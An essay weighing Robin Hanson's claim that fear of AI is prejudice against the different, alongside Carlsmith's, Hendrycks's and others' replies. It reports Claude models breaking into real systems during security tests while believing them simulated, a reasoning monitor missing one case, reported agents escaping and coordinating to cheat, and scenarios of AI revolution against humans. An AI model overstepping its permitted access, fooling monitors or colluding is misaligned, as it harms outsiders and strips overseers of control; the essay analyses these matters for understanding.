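# Does AI risk discourse "other" the AIs? Robin Hanson's charge and Joe Carlsmith's assessment

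## Hanson's charge: fear of AI as fear of the different

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that fear of advanced AI is largely prejudice against minds that differ from human ones, combined with a wish to control what later generations will value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith assessed this charge in a January 2024 essay. He thought Hanson hadn't argued enough for the claim that AIs will resemble people, but he took seriously the discomfort about controlling future values. Carlsmith has since joined the AI company Anthropic, as he mentions in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025).

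To "other" a group is to treat it as alien and suspect because it differs from one's own, and to unite against it. People mostly use the verb about race, religion or nationality. Hanson uses it to criticize AI risk discourse, the writing and advocacy of people who think advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

The best-known form of the argument Hanson is attacking comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, restates it. The paper argues that AI progress has no ceiling at the human level. In the board game Go, programs took about a year to get from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. A system with that kind of lead in every field, including science and war, would be a superintelligence. Bensinger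 and colleagues think it would very likely pursue goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. The standard example is the "paperclipper", an agent whose goal, such as making paperclips, is worthless to humans. It would have no malice toward humans, but they occupy land and use energy that it could use to make paperclips, and they might switch it off. Bensinger and colleagues conclude that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. In this argument, the danger comes from great power used to pursue bad goals, not from strangeness itself. An AI that thought in an utterly unfamiliar way would be harmless if its goals were good.

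Hanson thinks the argument persuades people for a different reason.

### The misfiring heuristic

Hanson gives his psychological explanation in *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, a 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks humans generally follow a rule of thumb, which is to be warier of things the more they differ from what is familiar. With living creatures, people also ally with those who differ less against those who differ more. Hanson grants that this often makes sense, because it is harder to predict and rely on what one understands poorly.

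Hanson finds a deeper reason in evolution. Groups of similar creatures, he writes, are often "fertile factions", meaning groups in which natural selection favours members who favour each other. For example, early humans who shared food and fought side by side would leave more offspring than loners. If they recognised each other by looking and sounding alike, a liking for their own kind would spread too. Many possible factions are infertile in this sense. Left-handed people, for instance, share a trait but have never formed a tribe that outbred a right-handed one.

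Selection also favours creatures that favour their descendants, and likeness matters much less here. Children often differ more from their parents than the parents' friends do, and grandchildren differ more still, yet people prefer them anyway. (Hanson notes exceptions, such as fathers who doubt that a child unlike them is theirs.) But in the past hardly anyone could help or harm descendants beyond great-grandchildren, and until recently nobody could favour descendants that lacked human DNA. So humans never evolved a general habit of favouring distant descendants that could offset their wariness of contemporaries who differ from them.

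People become wary when they hear that AIs may come to differ greatly from them and become very capable, perhaps quickly. Hanson thinks this wariness is misplaced because AIs are descendants, his word for whatever minds come after humans and inherit from them. He expects AIs to inherit a great deal, including humour, love, markets and law. If selection had acted on cases like this one, he thinks, humans would feel about AIs roughly as they feel about grandchildren. He writes that "hate" and "intolerance" aren't overly strong terms for the present attitude, and he counts "mind-control" and "lobotomy" among the things frightened people want to do to AIs.

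Hanson's argument depends mostly on counting AIs as our "descendants". Parents evolved to love children unlike themselves because those children carry their genes. AIs carry none, so Hanson needs culture to count as the same kind of inheritance. His claim that cultural evolution has been the main driver of human evolution for at least ten thousand years helps. But we can't tell from the history of human ancestors how much of human culture a given AI absorbs, or whether it absorbs the parts that made children safe to raise. One reader replied under the post that humans also evolved instincts against predators, parasites and hostile tribes. If advanced AIs act like those, then the instinct is working properly. Whether it misfires depends on what the AIs turn out to be like, and the people whose fear Hanson is trying to explain already have a view about that.

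### The one-factor model

Hanson drew his diagnosis from conversations as well as evolutionary theory. He had heard a rumour that forecasters and subject experts had discussed four large risks at length, and that AI was the only one where discussion failed to close the gap between them. That matched his own experience of people talking past each other, so he invited a range of people to discuss AI risk with him and recorded most of the conversations. His list has fourteen entries, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the AI researcher Katja Grace and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. By 19 May 2023 he had posted his conclusions as *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*.

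Hanson found great diversity of opinion and offered what he called his best one-factor model of it. A one-factor model summarizes each person's opinions with the single number that best predicts them. In Hanson's model, that number measures partiality, or how strongly a person favours "our" end of a line from humans to AIs. He thinks this division provokes more partiality than almost any other that people care about.

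Hanson says that people partial to humans tend to share other opinions too. They expect human values to change slowly and to stay within bounds set by some human core. They think good reasons drive much of that change, while Hanson thinks impersonal social forces mostly do. They attribute today's peace among people, firms and nations to goodwill, while he credits law and competition. They expect early AIs to differ more from humans in values and style of thought, and then to change further and faster. They also expect AIs to be less varied, more selfish and deceptive, and better able to coordinate a violent revolution. They give AI experiences less moral weight, and many worry that AIs would have no experiences at all. Those most worried want AIs under much tighter control than anyone accepts for most humans and organisations. Hanson compares these people to those partial to their own race,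 gender or nation, who tend to think poorly of outsiders' abilities and motives and to believe that the members of each group share an essence.

In an added note, Hanson wrote that these opinions correlate with each other. He took this as evidence that partiality is an important force behind them, since the correlations would otherwise be "puzzling and hard to explain".

A belief about how training works could explain most of the cluster of views that Hanson attributes to fear of the different. Suppose Ana and Ben care about humans over AIs to exactly the same degree. Both would accept a small risk of human extinction for the benefits of AI, and both would refuse a large one. Ana believes that training gives developers little control over what an AI ends up wanting. She therefore expects AIs to have alien values and to deceive people, since an agent whose goals its makers would dislike has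 a reason to hide them. She also thinks a revolt is possible and strict control is sensible. Ben believes that AIs built to do human jobs will pick up human habits along the way, so he expects none of this and finds strict control insulting. An interviewer who talked to both would hear most of Hanson's cluster from Ana and its opposite from Ben, and might well attribute the difference to Ana's attachment to her own species.

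The same thing can happen in a hypothetical group of a hundred people, all as partial to humans as Ana and Ben. Fifty accept Ana's premise, and of those, 80 percent expect AIs to deceive and 80 percent want AIs locked down. Among the fifty who reject the premise, 20 percent hold each opinion. If the two opinions are unrelated within each camp, 32 of the accepters and 2 of the rejecters hold both. That makes 34 people, compared with 25 if the opinions were unrelated across the whole group. The correlation between the opinions is 0.36, and partiality contributes nothing to it because everyone is equally partial.

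Hanson could reasonably reply that some of his cluster concerns humans, and that a premise about how AI training works doesn't show why nations keep the peace or how fast human values drifted in the past. Those items are his best evidence, but a broader factual belief would cover them too. Someone who thinks that values depend heavily on the machinery of a particular kind of brain will expect humans to stay recognisably human while they keep that brain, will regard human goodwill as real and durable, and will doubt that a differently built mind has either goodwill or feelings. A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested another explanation, which is that Hanson and his guests disagree about whether AIs will have values at all, as opposed to mindlessly optimising for something, and that their other disagreements follow from this.

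Hanson grants in the same post that seeing differences can cause othering, as well as the reverse. This concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. If beliefs about AIs can produce partiality, then the correlation he observed fits both explanations and can't favour his. His fourteen conversations couldn't separate the two either, because he judged his guests' partiality from the same talk in which they told him what they expected of AIs. A fairer measure of partiality would exclude danger. One could ask people how they would weigh a human's interests against those of an AI that they must assume to be conscious, kind and law-abiding, and then check whether the answers predict their forecasts of catastrophe among people who agree about the technology.

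Hanson's own case fits the model badly. He writes that even if he felt much more partial to humans, he would still think it far too early for strong regulation, because an apocalypse soon requires a coincidence of too many unlikely factors. By his own account, then, this factual judgement doesn't depend on his sympathies. He held a similar view well before he offered the diagnosis. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he argued that people would know more about the problem later and that effort spent now had a downside.

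People can also take human extinction seriously as a possibility while feeling little partiality to humans. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, attacks utilitarians at AI companies, people who want to maximise total well-being whoever has it. He says they imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. If he describes them correctly, they are an example. Hanson's single scale should place them among the people least worried about what AIs will be like, and perhaps they are, but the scale doesn't separate people who expect humans to survive from people who don't much mind if humans die out.

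### What the forecasters disagreed about

A study from the same spring partly tests Hanson's charge. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (Forecasting Research Institute, March 2024), describes how 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 working on their disagreement. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with strong records in prediction, and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were domain experts whom the institute found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community, which includes many people worried about AI. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would most change each side's views, most of them due to be settled by 2030.

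Participants changed their estimates little. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the reason, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and the median sceptic had put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Different short-term expectations also explained little of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that resolving one of the best cruxes would close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

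The groups' long-run forecasts were surprisingly similar. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. For a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics gave 30 percent and the concerned group 40. They disagreed mostly about pace. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also differed over how often AIs would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

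This fits the one-factor model poorly. If the concerned group's worry came from a dim view of AIs as a group, one would expect the two sides to differ over whether AI goes badly, but they differed much more over when. The concerned group's starting point also fits Hanson's charge poorly, because people with a rosy picture of their own side don't usually begin with the species it has wiped out. The group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, and gave humans and the large mammals of most continents as its example.

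Still, the study can't refute him. Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure partiality, they studied only 22 people, and an expectation that AIs will develop lethal goals is the kind of belief Hanson thinks partiality produces. They also acknowledge that something other than argument may explain why the groups failed to converge. They found that one highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. That looks like a sort of group loyalty, though to one's intellectual circle rather than to the human species. They later published the work in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

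The survey that Hanson quotes in his post is weak evidence in the same direction. YouGov found that 46 percent of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, with no meaningful difference by region, gender or political party. American parties differ sharply over immigration, so if partiality toward humans were one more expression of a general preference for one's own kind, fear of AI should also differ somewhat by party. Hanson can answer that partiality toward humans varies separately from partiality toward natives, but then his comparison with people who look down on foreigners explains less than it seemed to.

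### Where a fear comes from and whether it is right

Even if Hanson is right about the psychology, and much of the dread is an old reflex, that doesn't make AIs less likely to be dangerous. If someone would feel the same dread whether or not AIs were dangerous, then P(dread | danger) equals P(dread | no danger), and by Bayes' rule the dread shouldn't change our estimate of the danger in either direction. Similarly, someone who fears all snakes can't tell from that fear whether a particular snake is venomous.

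A debunking story of this kind can give us reason to stop treating a feeling as evidence, but not to dismiss an argument. Frightened people may accept bad arguments for being frightened, so if Hanson is right, we should be less impressed by how many people find the case for AI risk convincing, though we would still have to examine the case itself.

Hanson writes that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of deviant styles of thought and less horrified by them, and he adds that this doesn't obviously make him wrong. He is right about that, and the same is true of the people whose fear of AI he attributes to their psychology.

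Hanson's diagnosis has more force against a moral conviction than against a forecast. He cites the common view among philosophers that an intuition is suspect when it reflects a hidden bias toward one's own group. This fairly challenges anyone who relies on intuition alone to hold that a future run by humans is better than an equally happy one run by AIs. It does little to weaken Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone will die, because an observer with no loyalty to humans could make the same prediction and also regret the eight billion deaths.

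### The charge in 2026

Hanson returned to the subject on 25 September 2026 with *Don't Other AIs*, which opens with him asking Grok 4.6, an AI model, to summarise the usual human pattern of "othering". In 2023 he had based his case on fertile factions and misfiring instincts. Here he starts from othering as a familiar social pattern and uses the title to urge readers not to do it to AIs.

Hanson's charge had changed less than the facts around it. *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* relied on two observations about the AIs of 2023, that humans strongly controlled, tested and monitored them, and that nobody had seen them develop or express substantially hostile intentions. Nine days before the new post, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a look back at the book of that name. They recounted how AI agents had begun breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, had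 reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. They also reported that groups of agents had coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. None of this requires hostility toward humans, and Yudkowsky's argument never did, but these events make it harder to maintain that people worry about AIs merely because AIs might someday be capable and different.

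## When is it wrong to fear or exclude what is different?

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (9 January 2024), Carlsmith asks whether fear of an uncontrolled alien mind is always the bad sort of othering. It is the fourth of ten essays in a series on how agents with different values should treat each other, and on the ethics of seeking and sharing power. In the series introduction, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith (2024) says he is mostly examining Yudkowsky's philosophical outlook, and he asks readers not to confuse their opinion of that outlook with their opinion of how dangerous AI is.

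Hanson's complaint has many parts. Carlsmith reconstructs it as an argument in three steps:

1. People worried about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely (a) to murder all the humans, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and (b) to have values that would leave the future nearly worthless.
2. Neither belief is true.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary favour toward one's own group.

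Carlsmith thinks the real dispute is over step 2, but step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 alone. Suppose a hospital stops hiring nurses from one college because its records show that they make more mistakes with medication. The hospital then learns that a clerk entered the data wrongly and the nurses are as careful as anyone. It treated them unfairly, but perhaps without anyone there disliking them. We would suspect dislike if the manager heard about the clerk's error and looked for another reason to turn them away. To show prejudice and not just error, Hanson needs the further premise that partiality explains the error better than bad evidence or bad reasoning does. He offers the correlations among his guests' opinions, but a shared belief about how AI training works could also produce those.

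People can also reasonably fear something that never happens. If forecasters give a hurricane a 20 percent chance of hitting a town, a family that leaves isn't foolish, even if the storm turns out to sea. Many people worried about AI similarly assign a probability to a bad outcome. To show that their fear is mistaken, Hanson would have to show that their estimates are too high on present evidence. Those estimates could be reasonable even if AIs turn out well.

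Conversely, a prejudiced person's fear can be accurate, as when a villager who distrusts every stranger meets one who has come to rob him.

The charge of prejudice also fits belief (b), a value judgement, better than belief (a), a forecast. Judging whether the AIs' future would be worth anything requires a standard of value, and worried humans use their own. If someone sees no value in a civilisation because its members enjoy unfamiliar things, that judgement may itself involve partiality.

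### Caring about digital minds

Hanson sometimes accuses his opponents of a bias in favor of biological minds. Carlsmith replies that committed AI risk people like Yudkowsky don't mind at all that AI minds are made of silicon, and that they generally care about AI welfare, at least if welfare means something like happy experience.

Carlsmith relies here on his own knowledge of the people concerned, but Hendrycks, who is critical of them, offers evidence that supports him. Hendrycks describes *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Bostrom did as much as anyone to make AI risk a subject of study. The paper argues that total well-being would eventually be much greater in a world of digital "super-beneficiaries", minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. By Hendrycks's account, it describes a compromise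 in which these minds get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get the rest. Hendrycks also reports that Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life originating on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans specifically. If humans vanished and blissful AIs inherited the cosmos, that would be a disaster only of the second kind, and it is hard to accuse people who think in these terms of caring only about biological life.

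Someone can care about AIs' welfare and still other them, though. People who would never let anyone beat a dog still keep dogs on leads, and colonial officials often professed concern for people they wouldn't allow to govern themselves. Hanson objects to control at least as much as to cruelty, and Carlsmith's reply doesn't address the objection to control.

Carlsmith concedes part of Hanson's charge. He worries that humanity will get the treatment of digital minds "horribly wrong", and he thinks AI risk discourse pays too little attention to some of the tensions between guarding against AIs and treating them well. For example, developers who suspect that an AI is dangerous may want to test it under false pretences, alter its values or switch it off. Doing any of these things to an innocent person would be seriously wrong.

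Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and character the company wants its AI model Claude to have, addresses this problem. Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it, including parts of the sections on safety and Claude's wellbeing. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human efforts to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. The company also admits that if Claude's values are trustworthy, it may be imposing controls that it would regret if it could verify those values. It would like Claude to be a "fellow stakeholder" and wants AI development to "go well for AI and humans alike", rather than casting the two as opponents.

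This is at least a coherent way to control something without thinking badly of it. Hospitals supervise new surgeons closely because nobody has seen them operate much, and the surgeons don't take it as an insult. But a surgeon agreed to the arrangement, draws a salary and can resign. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's position differs from an employee's in rights, compensation and consent. Hanson could fairly call this a large difference.

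### Bob and the bears

Carlsmith next argues that some differences deserve fear. His example is Bob, who, unlike most people, likes to murder. If Bob gets a lot of power, parents are right to hold their babies close, and often right to try to control him. Carlsmith writes that "liberal tolerance has never been a blank check". He adds that not all fear is hatred. Earlier in the series he discusses Timothy Treadwell, the subject of Werner Herzog's film *Grizzly Man*, who tried to be gentle with bears and was eventually eaten by one. A hiker who keeps well away from bears may love them as much as Treadwell did.

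Bob is an easy case because the difference people fear in him, that he enjoys murder, is itself dangerous. A foreign accent is at most evidence of some other trait, and usually poor evidence. For an AI, being made of silicon is like having an accent, while having a goal it would pursue even if people died as a result is like enjoying murder. The standard argument for AI risk is about goals, so it concerns the kind of difference that can justify fear. But Carlsmith stipulates what Bob wants, and nobody yet knows what a future AI will want. Carlsmith himself warns that people have a long history of mistaking mere difference for the kind that kills babies.

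A reader of the essay commented that Carlsmith's reconstruction leaves out one part of Hanson's complaint. Prejudiced people tend to see members of a rival group as all alike, and Hanson denies that AIs would form a single natural coalition against humans. The reader compares AIs to smart people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces but don't think of themselves as a side. Plotters also have to tell others about the plot, and anyone they tell might expose it. If each AI they approached had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting them, a plot that needed 300 AIs would stay secret only about 5 percent of the time.

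This reasoning is much stronger for AIs from rival companies than for copies of one model. Copies with the same dispositions may all report the plot or all keep quiet, in which case recruiting 300 of them is hardly riskier than recruiting one. Expecting copies of a model to act alike is often accurate, which it never is for the members of a nation. Another commenter replied that disunity might not help much, because if few of the AIs are reliably on humanity's side, people could lose control to a divided group of them, with much the same result for humanity.

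### Every ethic draws lines

Carlsmith also doubts that opponents of prejudice value difference for its own sake. When they explain what is wrong with racism or speciesism (discounting a creature's interests because of its species), they usually name something that the excluded share with everyone else, such as personhood or sentience. This kind of explanation still allows people to treat things that lack the shared trait differently. They may eat apples but not babies, and own laptops but not slaves. A Furby, a talking toy, shouldn't get the vote even if it is programmed to say "Biden".

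Hanson can agree with Carlsmith that every ethic has a boundary. That doesn't show that any particular boundary is in the right place, since slave-owners drew boundaries too. Carlsmith's point refutes critics who object to excluding anything at all, but Hanson objects to excluding AIs because he thinks they will have enough in common with humans to belong inside the boundary.

People also use different criteria to decide whom to care about and whom to trust with freedom or power. A four-year-old can suffer, so nobody may hurt her, but she may not drive or vote. A violent prisoner loses his freedom but keeps his right to medical care. Someone could similarly think that AIs deserve kind treatment but that no AI should run the power grid. In much of their argument, Hanson and his opponents mix up concern and trust, because "othering" can mean a lack of either.

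It is hard to check whether AIs are like us in the ways that matter for moral concern. Anthropic notes that people judge whether other creatures have feelings by how closely their behaviour and bodies resemble ours, and Claude's mix of likenesses and differences matches no human or animal. An AI that learned to write from human text may describe feelings whether or not it has any. Anthropic adds that the cost of treating AIs well can influence people's judgement of whether they matter. Slave-owners had a similar incentive to discount the people they enslaved. Prejudice is most likely to do damage where the evidence is poor and one answer is more profitable, and AI companies are now in that position.

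### Expansion into mind-space

Hanson supports including AIs by comparing their development to settling space. In the Overcoming Bias post that presents his one-factor model, he describes AI development as civilisation expanding into "mind-space", the range of possible kinds of mind, much as it might settle the solar system and then the galaxy. He says both would increase what civilisation can do and how fast it grows. Hanson expects space settlers to become somewhat different from people on Earth, and he sees no good reason to feel very partial to Earth's descendants over theirs. He thinks the same about descendants with unfamiliar styles of thought. Many people strongly feel otherwise, but he argues that the selection that produced their factional instincts shouldn't apply to expansion into new territory.

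The analogy poses some difficulty for people who care only about well-being. If they would be as glad of a happy city on Mars as of one on Earth, but would recoil from an equally happy city of AIs, they need to explain why they consider the AIs' happiness worth less.

The comparison with Mars does less to show that AIs are safe. Mars is empty, and settlers who go there leave Earth's land and electricity to those who stay behind. AIs might be new arrivals in mind-space, but their computers are on Earth and use the same power grids as everyone else. And if a colony on Mars built weapons that could destroy Earth, people on Earth would want to inspect them, and could want this without caring which planet people live on.

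### Favouring one's own

Hanson assumes that partiality to humans needs a good reason. Many people would say it doesn't, just as a mother needs no reason to be partial to her children. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, defends a view of this kind in his September 2026 essay, so he openly accepts some of what Hanson treats as a fault.

Hendrycks argues mostly from the consequences of impartiality. If AIs could get more pleasure per watt than humans and exist in far greater numbers, a consistent utilitarian would have to give all resources to the AIs and none to humans. He thinks most people find this appalling and are right to. He thinks impartiality is just as unattractive within families, and cites the philosopher Peter Singer's admiration for Paul Farmer, a physician who loved his own daughter more than other children and faulted himself for a lack of empathy.

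Hendrycks suggests an alternative called Eigenism, in which people weight each other's well-being by how closely connected they are. A father may care much more about his child than about a stranger and still care about the stranger. Humans could likewise give AIs moral consideration where appropriate without letting AIs replace them.

Readers objected to both halves of this in the comments on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum post that recommended the essay. One complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality is wrong because he dislikes where it leads, and pointed out that slave-owners would have disliked it for the same reason. The complaint is fair, since the essay contains little direct argument against impartiality. But slave-owners stood to lose a privilege they had no right to, whereas people who object to their own extinction stand to lose their lives.

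Another reader asked whether Eigenism would justify sexism, since people often feel closer to their own sex. The reader acknowledged that Hendrycks denies the theory supports racism, but said a table in the Eigenism paper gives the family dog about 75 percent of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined.

Eigenism might not prevent the outcome that Hendrycks fears if people add up the weighted well-being. Eight billion humans, each with a weight of 1 and a well-being of 1, would total 8 billion. An AI with a weight of only 0.001 but a well-being of 10, because it feels more pleasure, would contribute 0.01, so more than 800 billion such AIs would outweigh humanity. Hendrycks could block this by limiting how much numbers count, or by giving existing people a right not to be killed or displaced. That right would protect humans well enough, but it wouldn't depend on favouring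 them, since well-behaved AIs could have it too.

Connection doesn't follow the boundary between species very closely. Someone who works with an AI every day may be more connected to it than to a stranger on another continent. If Hanson is right that AIs will inherit much of human culture, a theory that assigns weight by connection might give them a good deal of it.

Favouritism can justify doing more for one's own side, but it is not a reason to think worse of outsiders. A mother may spend her savings on her son and nothing on the boy next door, but her love for her son is no evidence that the other boy stole a bicycle. Similarly, Hendrycks may be right that humans can care more about their own survival than about the happiness of AIs. This is no reason to expect AIs to threaten that survival.

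## Will AIs resemble us, and will law restrain them?

Hanson has two reasons for thinking that AIs are no more likely than future humans to kill people or take their property. He expects AIs to think and act roughly as humans do, because companies will design them for human jobs. He also thinks humans mostly keep the peace because of law, competition and fear of reprisal, and that these will restrain AIs too. Either claim could be true without the other, because AIs with very strange values might obey the law, and AIs with human values might still rob us, as humans have often robbed each other.

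### Built for human jobs

Hanson made his economic case in his April 2023 Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* Jobs and workplaces developed around humans, so an AI that behaves roughly like a human will fit into them most smoothly. Companies choose how their AIs behave, and customers choose among the companies. Both see what the AIs do every day, and companies can also test them in unusual situations. Hanson argues that the company and its customers bear most of the harm when an AI misbehaves, so they have good reason to look for problems. He grants that AIs may act weirdly in unfamiliar situations and may deceive when they can get away with it, but he says that humans do the same, which is why people test and monitor each other.

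Carlsmith calls this part of Hanson's story "under-argued". He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the premise that companies will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that AIs will have values like ours in the ways that matter. Suppose a firm employs two bookkeepers. One is honest, and the other would empty the accounts if he were sure of getting away with it, but never has because auditors come every quarter. The firm sees the same conduct from both and would promote either. Similarly, developers reward what an AI does, so AIs with different goals can get the same rewards as long as behaving well serves those goals.

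Carlsmith also complains that Hanson tends not to say how alien is too alien. As Carlsmith understands him, Hanson expects even unrestrained competition to produce a complex, diverse ecosystem of AIs that keeps some legacies of the present. Carlsmith asks whether a diverse ecosystem of different office supplies would be much better than one of paperclips.

Hanson's claim is also limited to early AIs. In the Overcoming Bias post that presents his one-factor model, he says these AIs will share many human values and habits. He expects AI values to change along with human ones while AIs are a minority of the economy, and to go on changing with less human influence once AIs dominate it. So by his own account, AIs will resemble humans less as humans lose the ability to correct them.

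Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the job-automation company Mechanize, argues from observation instead. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, seemed ethical when people talked to it. Barnett acknowledges that it might have been lying about its motives, or might have understood human morality without caring about it. He finds it more plausible that alignment generalises well, like many other things AI models learn. This is a better argument than the one from job roles, because people can check it by watching what AIs do in situations their makers didn't plan for.

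### Reckless, but not hostile

Several such situations arose by accident in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that one company was real, but attacked it because it assumed the company was part of the exercise, since it had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

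In July, Anthropic said the models apparently believed the targets were simulated. By September, it thought their reasoning was biased toward that belief. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, but separate copies shown the same evidence without the history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Researchers then reran the model from points midway through the incident, editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the system was real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

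This partly supports Hanson, who wrote in 2023 that nobody had seen AIs develop substantially hostile intentions. Nothing in these four cases looks like hostility to humans. People also talk themselves into believing that a convenient act is harmless, though that is not the kind of resemblance Hanson needs. But we can't infer much about what the models value from their lack of hostility. An agent that cares about people and an agent that cares only about its task could both have attacked these systems without malice, and Yudkowsky fears the second kind. The cases also provide little evidence about coordination, because each model was working alone. Mythos 5 was later more candid about possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

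The incidents give more reason to doubt Hanson's confidence in testing. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One of its newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The systems the models entered belonged to neither Anthropic nor its customers. Hanson did allow for such cases, proposing to extend liability law and perhaps require insurance where failures might hurt outsiders more than the organisations responsible.

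When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent. This improvement fits Hanson's expectation that companies with reputations to protect will fix problems, but few people would trust a system that was still willing to cause severe harm 30 percent of the time. The four cases also leave out one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

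### Peace without shared values

If law and the threat of reprisal are mainly what restrain AIs, Hanson's argument doesn't require them to have good values. He made this case as early as 2010, in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had warned that a powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster, even if it were merely neutral about human existence. Hanson answered that our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, but humans have since developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which work between people who differ. Each side must know what behaviour to expect from the other and be able to translate the other's language, but they don't otherwise have to want the same things.

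Wanting different things can reduce conflict. If you want a house by the sea and rich newcomers prefer the mountains, they won't outbid you. But different tastes do less to prevent competition for land and electricity, which are useful for almost any goal.

Hanson allows that AIs might turn violent. In the Quillette essay he describes a mild revolution, in which AIs seize only their own freedom, and a "grabbier" one, in which a coalition of AIs and their allies also takes other assets. The mild kind would cost humans little, because AIs are easy to copy and competition would push their wages down to about the cost of running them, leaving little profit in owning an AI as a slave. Hanson therefore advises against enslaving AIs that might resent it. He thinks the main danger is that people will refuse AIs their freedom out of fear, in which case othering AIs would help cause the revolt that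 people fear.

In a grabby revolution, most humans might die by violence or starve. Hanson says such revolutions have happened before and could happen again, with or without AI, whenever some coalition thinks it temporarily has enough force. For example, most working adults today might try to kill all the retirees and take their property. Some people think this doesn't happen mainly because of altruism and morality, and worry that AIs will lack both. Hanson says economists instead credit the threat of legal punishment and social disapproval. Would-be robbers should also worry that a successful revolution would make another one easier, and that they might be the next victims.

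Hanson's example of retirees is less reassuring than he intends. Workers expect to grow old, so a rule against robbing the old protects them too, and many retirees are their parents. No AI expects to become human. But an AI that newer models will soon surpass would benefit from a rule that protects the property of the less capable, so it might hesitate to set a precedent by robbing humans.

AIs could agree on a rule that protects old AIs and leaves humans out. Hanson's 2010 advice applies to this problem. He recommended that humans and "strange potentially-powerful creatures" live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both, and that the same institutions keep the peace within each group and between them. For example, if a single land registry records everyone's claims, AIs can't easily void humans' deeds without casting doubt on their own.

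### When punishment becomes unlikely

Carlsmith objects that Hanson takes too much for granted here. Legal and social incentives now protect humans from murder and violent disempowerment, but they may stop doing so if AIs have most of the "hard power", the ability to compel others by force.

Suppose that a group of AIs would gain 100 units of value by seizing human property and lose 1,000 if punished for it. If the chance of punishment is 50 percent, the expected loss is 500 and the group leaves humans alone. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is 50 and the group comes out ahead by seizing the property. The break-even point is 10 percent. Only the likelihood of enforcement differs between the two cases, since the group's values, the law and the penalty are the same.

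The risk of later revolutions, which Hanson raises, adds another cost. Suppose the group already owns 200, so that it would have 300 after the seizure, and there is a 30 percent chance that a later revolution takes all of it. That expected loss of 90, plus the 50 from punishment, comes to 140, which is more than the 100 gained, so the seizure no longer pays. But if the group puts the chance of a later revolution at 10 percent, the total is only 80 and the seizure pays again. So fear of precedent can protect humans after the courts have weakened, but only if AIs think robbing humans would put their own property at risk, rather than seeing humans as a special case.

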